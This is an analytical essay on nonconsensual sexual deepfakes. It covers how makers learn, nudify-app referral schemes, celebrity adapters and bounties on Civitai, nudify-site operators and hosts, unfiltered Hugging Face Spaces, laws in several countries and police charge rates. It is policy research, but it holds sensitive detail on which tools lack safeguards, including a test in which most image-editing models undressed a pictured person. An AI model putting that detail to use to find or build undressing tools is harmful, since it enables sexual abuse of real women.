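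Someone who spends weeks watching others receive this praise might decide to earn some. In Medeiros and colleagues' data, comments praising what others had shared outnumbered teaching comments by about six to one. Most new makers had probably seen plenty of praise before they posted their first image, so the reasoning that suggests teachers influenced them would suggest that admirers did too. The two kinds of influence call for different policies. Taking down guides makes it harder to learn, but people who learn anyway can still win admiration. Closing the forum would remove both the audience and the teachers, so if the number of images then fell, we couldn't tell which of them had mattered.

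### Learning in lawful communities, from friends, or not at all

Ding and colleagues describe communities for making deepfakes as an "entry point" where beginners learn from experienced members. Some of Mink and colleagues' interviewees describe lawful communities similarly. The moderator of a large group for AI-made sexual content said some members arrive knowing "absolutely nothing" and come to learn. Another interviewee, who wanted to train a model on an invented character, found that the most talented people were in communities for explicit material. Others had seen people selling guides to training image models.

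The technique for depicting an invented character also works for a real person, so someone can learn it in a community that bans sexual deepfakes, from people unaware of his purpose. A rule limited to forums devoted to abuse would miss this route, but extending it to cover such communities would also restrict a great deal of lawful teaching.

Many makers don't need to be taught. One of the Australian offenders interviewed by Flynn and colleagues called making a fake "quite a simple task" and was surprised by how easy it was. Any instruction may have come from friends. Louis recalled that friends who admired his fakes asked how he had made them. The Telegram bot in South Korea required no instruction either, and *My body is not your Porn* describes how such tools let people move rapidly from consumer to producer.

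The makers who depend on teachers are therefore most likely beginners who want to use open models. Even if they all gave up on open models after losing a teacher, the effect on the total number of deepfakes would depend on how many they make compared with people who use apps and chatbots, and how many of them switched to an app.

### Customers who recruit customers

On Reddit, Medeiros and colleagues found little of the technical discussion that is common in the 4chan threads. The fine-tuned model that 4chan members mentioned most, 1,049 times, came up 18 times in the Reddit data. They could, however, reliably identify advertising for nudify apps on Reddit. Of the 17,386 accounts, 1,543 mentioned at least one of the apps on the researchers' list, and 1,021 of those (66%) also posted a referral link.

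A referral link contains a code that identifies the person who shared it. In one scheme, a user received two free credits when a friend bought some, so customers advertised the app in return for more images. Some users opened each other's links to collect the reward. Under one post advertising an undressing bot, 380 further replies contained referral links. Some accounts replied up to ten times in quick succession, which the researchers take as a sign of automation.

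The 66% may overstate how many of those who talk about nudify apps also advertise them, because the team compiled its list of apps from Reddit submissions that contained hyperlinks, which favours apps that people promote with links. The team also counted links and could not see how many people followed one, paid for credits or made an image. The study therefore shows a large effort to recruit, but the number of recruits is unknown. Companies give away credits for recruiting, which suggests that they think it works.

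This also happens outside Reddit. *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* (Puglielli and Craanen, 2025) describes users who promote and sell access to deepfake tools on adult forums, 4chan and X, and through search engines.

A referral link gives curious people the address of a service while they are reading about it, and they can use the service without learning how to make deepfakes. Such links may matter more than any guide for the impulsive makers described earlier, although nobody has tested that.

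The people who share the links may be easier to deter than the teachers on 4chan. They stand to gain only a few credits, so even a small risk of punishment could outweigh the reward. Most are not very committed, and the average promoter posted referral links only 2.4 times. But prosecuting a thousand people for two or three posts each would take a lot of police time, and others could quickly replace them. The companies that run the apps control the reward, so a company that stopped offering it would remove the incentive for all of its promoters at once. When one app announced in October 2025 that it could cancel rewards and remove credits, mentions of the app on Reddit fell sharply.

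### What a better study would look like

Researchers could test whether people need teachers by following a forum before and after a teacher or guide disappears for reasons unrelated to the newcomers, such as a text-hosting service closing down. They would compare users who arrived shortly before with users who arrived shortly after, and check a similar forum whose guides stayed online, in case interest was falling everywhere. If guides matter, a smaller share of the later arrivals should start making deepfakes.

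Requests for finished images might also rise, as people who could not learn to make them asked others to do it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) uses posts on 4chan's adult request board as a measure of demand. Researchers would also need to count links to nudify apps, since a fall in new makers on the forum would mean much less if the same people had switched to an app.

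This would have been possible with the forum that Medeiros and colleagues studied, because many of the guides they had examined were no longer accessible by the time they submitted their paper. They do not report whether fewer newcomers became makers afterwards.

The small numbers would make an effect hard to detect. Seventy-one new makers in 165 days is about 39 in three months. If that fell to 20 in the three months after the loss of a guide, the drop would be unlikely to be chance, but a drop to 29 easily could be. It would help to study several forums together, or a site where people keep the same account, because most newcomers can't be detected on 4chan.

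Such a study would measure the effect of losing access to instruction. To test deterrence, researchers would need a case in which police charge a well-known teacher while the guides stay online. If other teachers then stopped posting when they could have continued, the most likely explanation would be fear of the law. But public threads would also go quiet if the teachers had moved to an encrypted group, so researchers would have to find out whether newcomers were still getting help in that group.

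## Which tools are used against whom, and how concentrated is the supply?

The adapters that people share online mostly depict famous women. Makers who target a private individual more often use a tool that needs only one photograph, such as a nudify app or a recent video model. A law against sharing identity adapters and a law against nudify apps would therefore protect different people. They would also affect different suppliers, since thousands of hobbyists upload adapters, while a smaller number of businesses run nudify sites for profit.

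### Models of real people on Civitai

Hawkins and colleagues collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" by December 2024. There were 34,439, four-fifths of them adapters, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times. The supply was still growing, with almost 2,400 new models that December.

The finding that 96% of such models target women comes from a smaller set. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face, another large host, for versions of two base models, Stable Diffusion and the newer Flux. They identified by hand 2,083 versions meant to depict real people, and 2,008 of those depicted women.

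Not all of the 34,439 models are tools for sexual deepfakes. A user can put an actress's face into a fake film poster as well as into pornography. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate images to test the models. Only 14.5% were tagged "sexy", and well under 1% were tagged "nude" or "nsfw", but the tags probably understate sexual use. At the time, Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly ban models of them, so uploaders had a reason not to mention a sexual purpose.

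Hawkins and colleagues did not test their estimate that making an adapter takes as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes. They took it from model descriptions and online tutorials. Some of the most popular models used about 200 pictures.

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted Civitai's models differently. Of 221,304 adapters, 33,804 (15%) were marked as imitating a real person. The two counts cover the same site over nearly the same two years, so they mostly overlap and should not be added together. Wagner and Cetinic identified 16,078 people from names in the models' titles and used a language model to determine their occupations. Actors were the largest group, followed by adult performers among the women and public figures among the men.

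These figures predate Civitai's promise to delete all the models that Hawkins and colleagues studied, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*. But copies of many of those models survive elsewhere.

### Paid requests for models

Civitai also let users request a model by posting a "bounty", which offered virtual currency worth a few dollars to whoever best fulfilled the request. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) analysed 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. It provides the best evidence there is on people soliciting tools, conduct that Medeiros and colleagues want the law to cover. Most bounties (2,984) asked for a LoRA, and most of the others asked for images. Bounties averaged $6.00 for adult content and $5.30 for everything else. Requesters had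 awarded the money in 84% of cases, so most requests were fulfilled.

Only 323 bounties, or 6.7%, sought the likeness of a real person. Of these, 289 were for women, and actors were by far the most common targets. Just 24 were explicit. That number is probably too low, because the language model used to sort the bounties did not process very explicit pictures, so bounties with such pictures were sorted by title and description alone. A harmless-looking request can also lead to sexual images later, since someone who obtains an adapter of an actress can combine it with a sexual model at home.

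Still, 323 requests in 15 months is only about five a week. Even if each had produced a new model, that would be about 1% of the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted. All 34,439 models together had earned their uploaders around $1,500 in tips, or about four cents per model. Some users also arranged payments privately, so the true total is higher, but most uploaders do not seem to have been hired or motivated by money. A ban on paid requests would therefore have little effect on the supply of adapters, whereas a ban on sharing them would at least apply to most of the people involved.

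The requests also came from beyond a small group of users. The most active 20% of requesters posted about 56% of the bounties for real people, compared with 53% for work-safe bounties in general. Without those users, nearly half of the requests for real people would have remained.

### Who appears in the images

The people depicted by shared models may not be typical of the people in the images. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes on 4chan's adult request board, a third of them videos. By their count, non-celebrities were the subjects of 55.8% of the deepfakes and 75% of the requests.

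The first of these shares is uncertain. Cui, Wu and Zhang used a language model to identify celebrities, and they counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity. The model classified 88 of 100 test images correctly. The true share of private individuals would be about 44% if all the errors were celebrities misclassified as private individuals, and about 68% if all the errors went the other way. Because the test used only 100 images, the real error rate could also be anywhere from roughly 7% to 20%.

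I expect more of the errors to be unrecognised celebrities, because the model was instructed to name a celebrity only when very confident and to treat messy backgrounds and uneven lighting as signs of an ordinary person. Minor influencers often photograph themselves at home. The figure for requests is safer, because even if 12 percentage points of it were missed celebrities, more than 60% of requests would still be for private individuals.

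Cui, Wu and Zhang compare their 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier research and conclude that makers have shifted towards ordinary people. There may well have been a shift, but the comparison exaggerates it because the earlier research included a marketplace that allowed only celebrities. The proportion depends heavily on where researchers look. In Fontana and colleagues' data on Grok, for example, it was nearly a quarter.

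Cui, Wu and Zhang also used a commercial detector to work out which base models had produced the material. It attributed about 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15% to Flux. For videos, it attributed 66.5% to Wan, an open model that can animate a single photograph. They do not report how accurately the detector distinguishes between models. They also left out 2,363 pictures in which only the clothing in a real photograph had been changed, the kind nudify apps typically make, because the detector tends to classify such pictures as real.

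These shares also don't show how many makers ran a model at home. Nudify sites are typically built on models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). A picture that the detector attributes to Stable Diffusion could therefore come from a hobbyist's computer or from a website that charges by the image.

### Why adapters rarely depict private individuals

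Members of the same 4chan board pointed to 4,216 models, either directly or through guides they linked to. The publishers of 1,451 of these models described them as sexual, and Cui, Wu and Zhang classified 864 of the 1,451 as identity adapters. The 864 adapters depicted only 492 different people, and 98.6% of the adapters were of female celebrities. Three-quarters of the requests on the board were for depictions of private individuals, so the adapters were useless for most requests.

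One reason is that training an adapter takes a set of photographs, which are easy to find for an actress. Another is that an adapter of someone's colleague would interest hardly anyone else, so publishing it would earn little admiration. Someone who wants a fake of a colleague can instead use a tool that works from one photograph. The detector's results fit this explanation. SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion with many celebrity adapters, accounted for 36% of celebrity images but 18% of other images. Wan accounted for 61% of celebrity videos and 71% of other videos.

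However, all three studies of shared models would have tended to miss private individuals. Hawkins and colleagues searched for the tag "Celebrity". Wagner and Cetinic excluded people whose profession was uncertain. Cui, Wu and Zhang had a language model pick out "celebrity names" from model titles, so it could have mistaken a private woman's name for a celebrity's. Still, Hawkins and colleagues found a model of an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers, and 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reports a bounty for a private person with no significant public presence online.

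People can also train an adapter and keep it to themselves. The 4chan member who said he had made one of every girl he knew may never have shared any. If so, a law against distributing adapters would not apply to him. Nobody knows how many people train adapters only for their own use.

On the 4chan board, images of celebrities made up about 31% of all the sexual deepfakes, or 44% with celebrity videos included. Even if shared identity adapters had produced all of this celebrity material and a law had prevented it, more than half of the deepfakes would remain, including nearly all those of private individuals. The real effect would be smaller, because makers can also produce fakes of celebrities from a single photograph.

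Such a law would do almost nothing for Julia, the former colleague in the invented case at the start, because Mark made her image with a general fine-tuned model and photographs from her profile. To protect her, the law would have to cover models like his. Of the 1,451 sexual models from the 4chan board, 587 were not identity adapters. General models are harder to ban because they can also generate pornography of people who do not exist. A law against nudify apps would help Julia if Mark had used one, and it would also help actresses, since the apps work on anyone's photograph.

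### The business of nudify apps

*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 websites that sell AI nudification. Cui, Wu and Zhang report that prices started at six cents an image.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found many more such sites in March 2026. It counted 181 that could turn an uploaded photograph of a real person into a sexual image. Together they had 40 million visitors a month. Most offered a few images free, then usually charged 10 to 50 cents an image or 10 to 20 dollars a month.

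The 40 million is probably too high as a measure of interest in nudifying. The 181 sites include face-swap tools and general image editors that lack safeguards, and many of their visitors may want something else. Someone who visits three sites may also be counted three times. The ten busiest of the 181 sites received 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026, or about 54 million a month. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports a little over 10 million visits for ten leading nudify sites in October 2025. Traffic may have grown over the winter, but the inclusion of face-swap tools and general editors probably explains much of the difference.

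The 181 sites do not include phone apps, however. In *Dangerous by Design*, the Tech Transparency Project reports finding more than 100 nudify apps in Apple's and Google's app stores in January 2026. *Apple, Google Face Scrutiny as ‘Nudify’ Apps Hit 483M Downloads* (Ticong, 2026) puts total downloads at 483 million, though a download does not show what someone used the app for.

About half of the visits to the ten busiest sites came from people who went straight to the address, and a quarter came from search engines. Only 691,000 visits, or 0.4%, came from Reddit. So the referral links that Medeiros and colleagues found on Reddit may bring in few customers, although someone who first arrives through a link may type the address the next time.

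There are fewer owners than sites, but nobody knows how many owners there are. Four-fifths of the sites hide their owner's registration details. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched 28 busy sites for shared features, such as a browser icon or support email address, and found at least 12 groups of sites that seemed to have a common operator. Some of its other evidence is weaker. For example, ten sites use the same address at one hosting company, but such companies often serve unrelated customers from a single address.

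The institute managed to identify 14 companies, registered in places as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. One of the busiest sites is registered in England and Belize, and its terms of service specify Estonian law. One entity collects customers' money and another provides the service, so even a prosecutor who identified both might struggle to establish who was responsible.

These businesses can make a lot of money. One site claims to have paid $2.6 million in commissions to people who referred customers, at up to 40% of what those customers spent. If that is true, the customers spent at least $6.5 million. The owner of a site like this has substantial income to protect, unlike a Civitai uploader who earned four cents from an adapter.

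Payments to these sites are hard to cut off. Square's name appeared on 39 of the 181 sites and PayPal's on 20, but the institute did not check whether customers could really pay that way. On the sites it examined closely, card payments went through companies that settled them in cryptocurrency, which makes it harder for payment companies to spot what the customer is buying. One site, with over a million visitors a month, recruited people to take payments through their personal accounts and advertised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

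The sites depend more visibly on ordinary technology companies. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages and protects sites from attack, served 104 of the 181 sites. Lakatos's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, a separate review of 85 nudify sites, found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery for 62. Customers could log in to 53 sites with a Google account.

### Undressing tools on Hugging Face

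Some open models are now as easy to use as a nudify app. Hugging Face hosts 2.9 million models, and its "Spaces" let people run them free in a browser.

In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) used a language model to read the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the output for explicit content, and none checked the request or the uploaded picture. Bouchaud and Semenzin also prompted nine models behind leading image-editing Spaces to make a clothed person in an AI-generated picture topless, and seven did so.

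Finally, for a week they ran their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded what people asked for and returned an error message instead of a picture. The Spaces received 1,081 different submissions, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 650) asked to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and nearly all of these were aimed at women.

Recognisable people accounted for only 3.6% of requests, which suggests that people use single-photograph tools mainly against private individuals, although Bouchaud and Semenzin could not tell how many of the other pictures showed real people. They also recorded no account details, so dozens of requests could have come from one user rewording a failed one. They regard the 73% as a minimum because they had not presented their Spaces as sexual. But the share might be lower on better-known Spaces, since an unfamiliar demo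 may attract people whom other tools have refused.

Unlike downloaded models, these demos run on Hugging Face's own computers, so the company can shut one down for every user at once. It could also look for them without waiting for complaints. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those that can make such images.

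### Many uploaders, few hosts

How concentrated the supply is depends on which part of it we look at:

| Part of the supply | Share of the largest | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaders of celebrity models on Civitai | 2.8% of models | Hawkins and colleagues |
| Named makers on the 4chan board | 3.2% of images and videos | *From Celebrities to Anyone* |
| Nudify sites and similar tools | about 22% of visitors | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
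| Delivery services for those sites | 58% of sites | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
| Base models for videos on the 4chan board | 66.5% of videos | *From Celebrities to Anyone* |

Adapters come from many people. Hawkins and colleagues counted 2,804 uploaders, half of whom had shared one model each. That half contributed only 4% of the models, while the rest uploaded about 23 each. The most active user uploaded 975, but deterring that person would have removed less than 3% of the total. The threat of punishment would have to stop hundreds of people to reduce the supply substantially. But nearly all the uploaders relied on one company, Civitai, which could change its rules for everyone.

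Image-making is less concentrated than Cui, Wu and Zhang suggest when they say the community depends on a small group of active makers. Their 61 named makers posted 21% of the material, and the top ten posted about 14%. Anonymous or occasional posters supplied the other 79%, though some of them may have been named makers posting anonymously. The leading makers may matter more than their output suggests, since requests rose when the most prolific one opened new threads.

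A few developers produce the base models that makers use most, but this gives governments little control over existing models because people already have copies. Users also take up new models quickly. Of the Flux adapters that Hawkins and colleagues examined on Civitai, 35% depicted real people, and the share was 44% for December 2024, four months after Flux came out. Rules for developers could therefore affect future models much more than existing ones such as Stable Diffusion or Wan.

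The supply of nudify apps looks like the best target. There are fewer owners than sites, the owners have income to lose, and two companies, Cloudflare and Vercel, deliver about three-quarters of the sites. Cloudflare has a large enough share to disrupt many sites at once. But it is unclear how long they would stay offline, because the software behind them lets owners move quickly to another provider, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue.

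## Do penalties for making, requesting or sharing the images deter?

It is not yet clear whether penalties for the images deter the people who make them, because most of the laws are new. In England and Wales, police charge someone in only about one in 20 of the intimate image offences they record, so makers have had little reason to fear being charged. Raising the chance of a charge would probably deter more people than raising the sentence, based on evidence from other crimes.

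### What the laws punish

*Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026) compares the laws of several countries for the Northern Ireland Assembly. Many punish sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult, and a smaller but growing number also punish making or requesting one. The last column of the table lists acts that these laws do not make a separate offence. A prosecutor may still be able to use a more general law, such as one against harassment.

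| Law | Acts covered and state of mind | Maximum prison term | Acts left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales (making and requesting since February 2026) | Intentionally making, requesting or sharing without a reasonable belief in consent; threatening to share | 6 months for making, requesting or simple sharing; 2 years for threats or sharing with certain motives | Possessing, viewing |
| South Korea (amended 2024) | Making; possessing, buying, saving or watching | 7 years for making; 3 years for the rest | Requesting without buying |
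| US federal: TAKE IT DOWN Act (May 2025) | Knowingly publishing or threatening to publish | 2 years | Making, requesting, possessing, viewing |
| Florida | Wilfully making or soliciting; possessing with intent to promote maliciously | 5 years | Possessing for private use, viewing |
| Texas | Making or distributing; threatening to, with intent to coerce, extort, harass or intimidate | 1 year; 6 months for threats | Requesting, possessing, viewing |
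| Australia, federal (2024) | Transmitting | 6 years; 7 if the sender also made or altered the image | Making without sending, requesting, possessing |
| South Australia | Making or distributing; threatening to distribute, meaning to cause fear or indifferent to it | 2 years; 1 year for threats | Requesting, possessing |
| EU directive (countries must comply by June 2027) | Sharing with the public, or threatening to, if the image shows sexual activity | Set by each country | Making, requesting, possessing, nudity alone |

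Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, Mark from the invented case would commit a crime as soon as he asked the forum for a sexual image of Julia, even if nobody made the image or the other members lived abroad. Accepting someone's offer to make one also counts as a request. He would commit a second offence by generating the image himself and a third by posting it. Under US federal law, only posting it would be a crime. In South Korea, forum members who saved or watched the image would also commit a crime.

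English prosecutors must show that Mark acted intentionally, that Julia did not consent and that he did not reasonably believe she had, but they do not have to prove his motive. This helps because so many people who share fakes say they did it for fun. The older English sharing offences still depend partly on motive. According to *The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), the two-year maximum for sharing applies if the sharer wanted to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or to obtain sexual gratification for himself or someone else, so a man who persuades the court that he was only joking faces the basic offence.

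The English law has gaps too. The image must look like a photograph or film, so the law would not cover the anime-style pictures that one of Mink and colleagues' interviewees described. It covers requests for an image but does not mention requests for a model or a guide. A defendant can also escape conviction by proving a "reasonable excuse", which the Act does not define. Ministers must review that defence and publish the results within two years.

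The EU directive leaves out much more. It requires member states to punish the public sharing of fakes in which someone appears to take part in sexually explicit activity. *The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reads this as excluding pictures that only show the person naked, which is what nudify apps typically produce. Fedorczyk, in *The EU approach to non-consensual sexual deepfakes*, calls the directive a minimal response and urges governments to go further when they write it into national law. Some already do. According to Bailie, the Netherlands punishes making or possessing a sexual image of someone without that person's knowledge or consent with up to a year in prison.

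Maximum sentences for sharing range from one year in Texas to ten in Canada. A simple comparison of the two places would be weak evidence on whether longer sentences deter, because Texas and Canada differ in so many other ways, including how often police act.

### The first people sentenced

James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. He pleaded guilty in April 2026, and in September a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison, as Cole (2026) reports in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The Act's publishing offence carries at most two years for images of adults, so most of the sentence must relate to the other crimes he admitted, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children.

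His case was extreme. From December 2024 to June 2025 he sent harassing messages to at least six women, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, a statement by the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio. He sent one victim's co-workers a fake video of her having sex with her father. He threatened to circulate images of other women unless their mothers sent him nude photographs, and he left voicemails threatening rape.

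Being caught did not stop him. According to Cole, police charged him with misdemeanours in January 2025, and he went on harassing his victims after his release. They charged him again in April, and he posted a $50,000 bond. More women came forward in June. The television network A&E dates the federal charges to June 23, about a month after the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law. He had already ignored two sets of charges by then, so a new federal offence seems unlikely to have deterred him. Locking him up kept him away from his victims, but through incapacitation rather than deterrence.

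Removing one tool would probably not have stopped him either, because he had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone.

In Australia's first federal case, by contrast, the offender avoided immediate prison. William Yeates, a law student, was 18 when he turned a young woman's graduation photograph into pornography and spread it through several accounts on X. In April 2026 he pleaded guilty to two counts of creating or altering sexual material without consent and two of using an online service to harass or offend, according to Mamamia's *'I was not yours to expose.' A 19-year-old's powerful words* (2026). The judge found "no malicious motive" (IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026)). The court sentenced him to two years and three months but released him under an order (Tech Times UK's *Man Who Used AI to Turn Teen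 Girl's Graduation Photo Into Pornography* (2026)).

Yeates offended between October 2024 and February 2025 and was sentenced about 20 months after his last offence. An English case took longer. *Defendant jailed for sharing hundreds of doctored intimate images of women* (2026), published by the barristers' chambers 2KBW, describes a man who posted doctored pictures of women he knew on a website, with degrading captions. Hampshire police learned of the website in January 2024, when a woman reported fakes made from her wedding photographs. The chambers announced his prison sentence in July 2026.

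Cases like these cannot show whether the law deters, because people who decided against making a deepfake for fear of arrest never appear in court. A maker who followed the news would learn that one man was sentenced to 15 years and another was released. Both had posted or sent their images where other people saw them, so he would learn little about the risk of making an image and keeping it to himself.

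### How often police charge anyone

The English making offence is too new for its early cases to show much. Better figures exist for intimate image abuse as a whole, which includes real photographs as well as fakes. The domestic abuse charity Refuge asked every police force in England and Wales for its records, and 25 gave a usable breakdown of outcomes. Jones reports in *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates* that these forces recorded 21,905 offences between July 2021 and February 2026, and charged or summonsed someone in 1,047 of them (4.8%).

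The charge rate fell as the law expanded. Recorded offences rose from 4,058 in the year to June 2022 to 5,151 in the year to June 2025, while charges hardly changed, from 236 to 233. During this period the Online Safety Act created new sharing offences and brought altered images clearly within the law. If makers judge the risk by how often police act, the expanded law gave them little more reason to worry.

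The campaign group #NotYourPorn found a similar rate across more forces. In October 2026 it and two legal organisations submitted a formal complaint about the policing of image-based abuse, *Super-complaint*, which puts the charge rate across 39 forces at 4.5% in 2025. It also contrasts 569 charges in 2025/26 with almost 25,000 reports to the Revenge Porn Helpline in 2025. The 4.5% charge rate is the better guide, because the comparison with helpline reports exaggerates the problem if one person contacts the helpline several times or describes something that is not a crime.

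The police had identified a suspect in at least 61% of all the offences recorded in Refuge's cases. That figure combines 1,047 charges with the 12,265 cases that Jones counts as ending without a charge despite a known suspect. In 6,848 of those 12,265 cases, the victim withdrew or could not continue supporting the investigation. In the other 5,417, she still supported it, but the police cited problems with the evidence.

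Those 5,417 cases are the best opportunity to increase the risk to offenders under existing law. Charging one in five of them would have roughly doubled the number of charges. It might not be difficult to do better. Refuge's staff describe officers who invited a suspect to a voluntary interview, which gave him time to destroy evidence, and others who took the victim's phone instead of prioritising the suspect's. In #NotYourPorn's survey, 65% of respondents who had gone to the police described problems with how officers gathered evidence. These respondents may have had worse experiences than most, since people with a grievance are more likely to answer a campaign's survey.

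Charge rates also vary between forces that apply the same law. Cheshire charged someone in 10.4% of cases, and Devon and Cornwall in 3.0%. Some of the difference may reflect what officers choose to record, because a force that records every minor complaint will charge a smaller share of cases. But if Cheshire's methods explain part of the difference, other forces could copy them.

None of these figures separates deepfakes from real photographs. When asked how many deepfake cases it had handled, Cleveland Police replied that it had no specific crime type for them until February 6, 2026. The charge rate for deepfakes may be lower, because a stranger can make one from a public photograph, whereas someone who shares a real intimate picture is often a former partner the victim can name.

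### Why more recorded cases could mean less abuse

South Korea seems to offer the best test of heavy penalties. It punishes every stage from making to watching, and it tightened its law in 2024 after journalists exposed networks of Telegram rooms where people made and shared fakes of women and girls they knew. More than 500 schools had victims, according to *My body is not your Porn*. That September, 6,000 women joined a protest in Seoul where demonstrators condemned lenient courts and police who seemed unwilling to investigate.

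However, a rise in recorded cases after 2024 cannot show that the law failed, because the number could rise even if fewer people were making deepfakes. Possessing and watching the images became crimes, so police had more kinds of offence to record. Victims who had seen the scandal on the news were more likely to recognise what had happened to them and report it. Public pressure also gave police reason to look harder.

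Police figures can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose people make fakes of 10,000 women in a year and 2% of the cases reach the police, who record 200. The next year, after a new law and much publicity, the number of women halves to 5,000, but 15% of the cases reach the police, who record 750. Recorded crime has nearly quadrupled even though abuse has halved. The police would also record 750 cases if the number of women had instead doubled to 20,000 and 3.75% of cases had reached them, so we could not tell from the recorded total whether the law had worked.

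In England, recorded threats to share intimate images rose by 344% between 2021/22 and 2024/25 in the 11 police forces that could provide figures. But police did not have to record these threats separately until January 31, 2024, so Jones attributes part of the increase to better record-keeping.

Arrest figures by age need the same caution, because pupils who show fakes around a school are much easier to identify than adults who post anonymously in foreign chat groups. Teenagers could therefore be most of those arrested even if most makers were adults.

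Surveys that ask people what they have done would be a better measure, and the United Kingdom allows a useful comparison. Making a sexual deepfake has been a specific offence in England and Wales since February 2026, while Bailie reports that Scotland and Northern Ireland were still working on their own offences that August. If the offence deters people, self-reported making should fall in England and Wales relative to Scotland and Northern Ireland.

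The survey would have to be large. About 6% of British adults admitted to this kind of abuse in Umbach and colleagues' 2026 survey. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 6% to 5% in one place, researchers would need roughly 8,000 respondents before the law changed and 8,000 after. Comparing the change in the rate in England and Wales with the change elsewhere would take about twice as many in each group. Researchers should ask only about the past year, because answers about anything done since the age of 18 would hardly reflect a recent change, but this would require still more respondents. People might also become less willing to admit to the abuse once it is a crime, which would look like deterrence.

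### Nine hours in prison

If a maker faced a one in 1,000 chance of a year in prison for each woman he targeted, his expected time in custody would be 8.76 hours per woman (8,760 hours in a year, divided by 1,000).

One in 1,000 is a guess, but the evidence makes it a reasonable one. Assume that victims find out about one fake in ten and, like the victims Flynn and colleagues interviewed, report one in five of those to the police. Police then charge someone in 4.8% of the offences they record. Multiplying the three gives

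$$0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.048 \approx 0.001$$

The first number is an assumption and the second is based on 15 people. In #NotYourPorn's survey, 56% of respondents had reported. Using that figure would raise the chance to about one in 370. On the other hand, a charge does not always lead to a conviction, and few convictions lead to the maximum sentence. In England the maximum for making an image is six months, which halves the nine hours.

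The risk of being charged grows with the number of victims. At one in 1,000 for each victim, a man who targets 50 women has almost a 5% chance of being charged, and more if the number of complaints draws police attention.

A government could double the expected nine hours by doubling either the sentence or the chance that an offender receives it, but the effect on him probably wouldn't be the same. Being caught brings shame, and perhaps the loss of his job, however long the sentence is. Let $p$ be the chance of being caught, $S$ the sentence and $C$ these other costs, measured by how much prison time he would accept to avoid them. He then expects to lose

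$$p\,(S + C)$$

If exposure would be as bad for him as another year in prison, his expected loss is 17.5 hours. Doubling the sentence raises it to 26.3 hours, while doubling the chance of being caught raises it to 35, because he is then also twice as likely to be exposed. If his friends would only laugh, $C$ is close to zero and the advantage of doubling the chance of being caught disappears. For the men in Flynn and colleagues' study whose friends admired their fakes, the shame might come mainly from people outside that group.

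This is one possible explanation for Nagin's finding that certainty deters more than severity. Another is that people tend to care less about the distant future, so the tenth year of a prison sentence, a decade away, may deter them less than an arrest that could come next week.

The finding has limits here because it comes from studies of other offences, such as unpaid fines and gun crime, whereas a sexual deepfake can be made at home in a minute. Deterrence also depends on the risk that people perceive, and a maker would hardly notice if his chance of being caught rose from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. The increase might have to be much larger, or the police might have to publicise their arrests, before it changed anyone's behaviour. The research also does not show that severity never matters, since an offence with no meaningful penalty would give people little to fear even if police caught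 everyone.

Severity and certainty are also harder to separate in law than in the formula. Because the English making offence can only go to a magistrates' court, prosecutors must bring the case within three years of the offence and within six months of having enough evidence. If police search a man's laptop four years after he made a fake, prosecutors cannot charge him with making it. A more serious offence would normally have no such deadline. Parliament has already addressed this problem for sharing. The *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* lists a longer time limit for prosecuting the less serious sharing offences among the Act's measures. A reform that looks like tougher punishment may therefore deter mainly by letting police pursue more cases.

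### Do makers know the law, and would a warning help?

A penalty cannot deter someone who doesn't know it exists. As a law student, Yeates was better placed than most people to know about Australia's new offence, but he began offending within months of its introduction. We don't know whether he had heard of it or thought about it when he offended.

An experiment could at least measure how knowing the law affects people's intentions. Researchers would explain the law to a randomly chosen half of the participants, then ask all of them how likely they would be to use a nudify app on a photograph of someone they know. A second version could vary the stated chance of being caught and the stated sentence separately, to see which matters more. The answers would be weak evidence about behaviour, because people sometimes do things they said they would never do, for example when they are bored and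 have a free app available.

The warnings that Flynn and colleagues suggest would reach people at that moment. A search engine could test them by randomly showing people who look for nudify apps a statement of the law, a message about the harm to victims, or no message, and then counting how many in each group clicked through to an app. If the legal message worked better than the one about harm, fear of punishment would be a likely reason. If both worked equally well, people might just be responding to the interruption.

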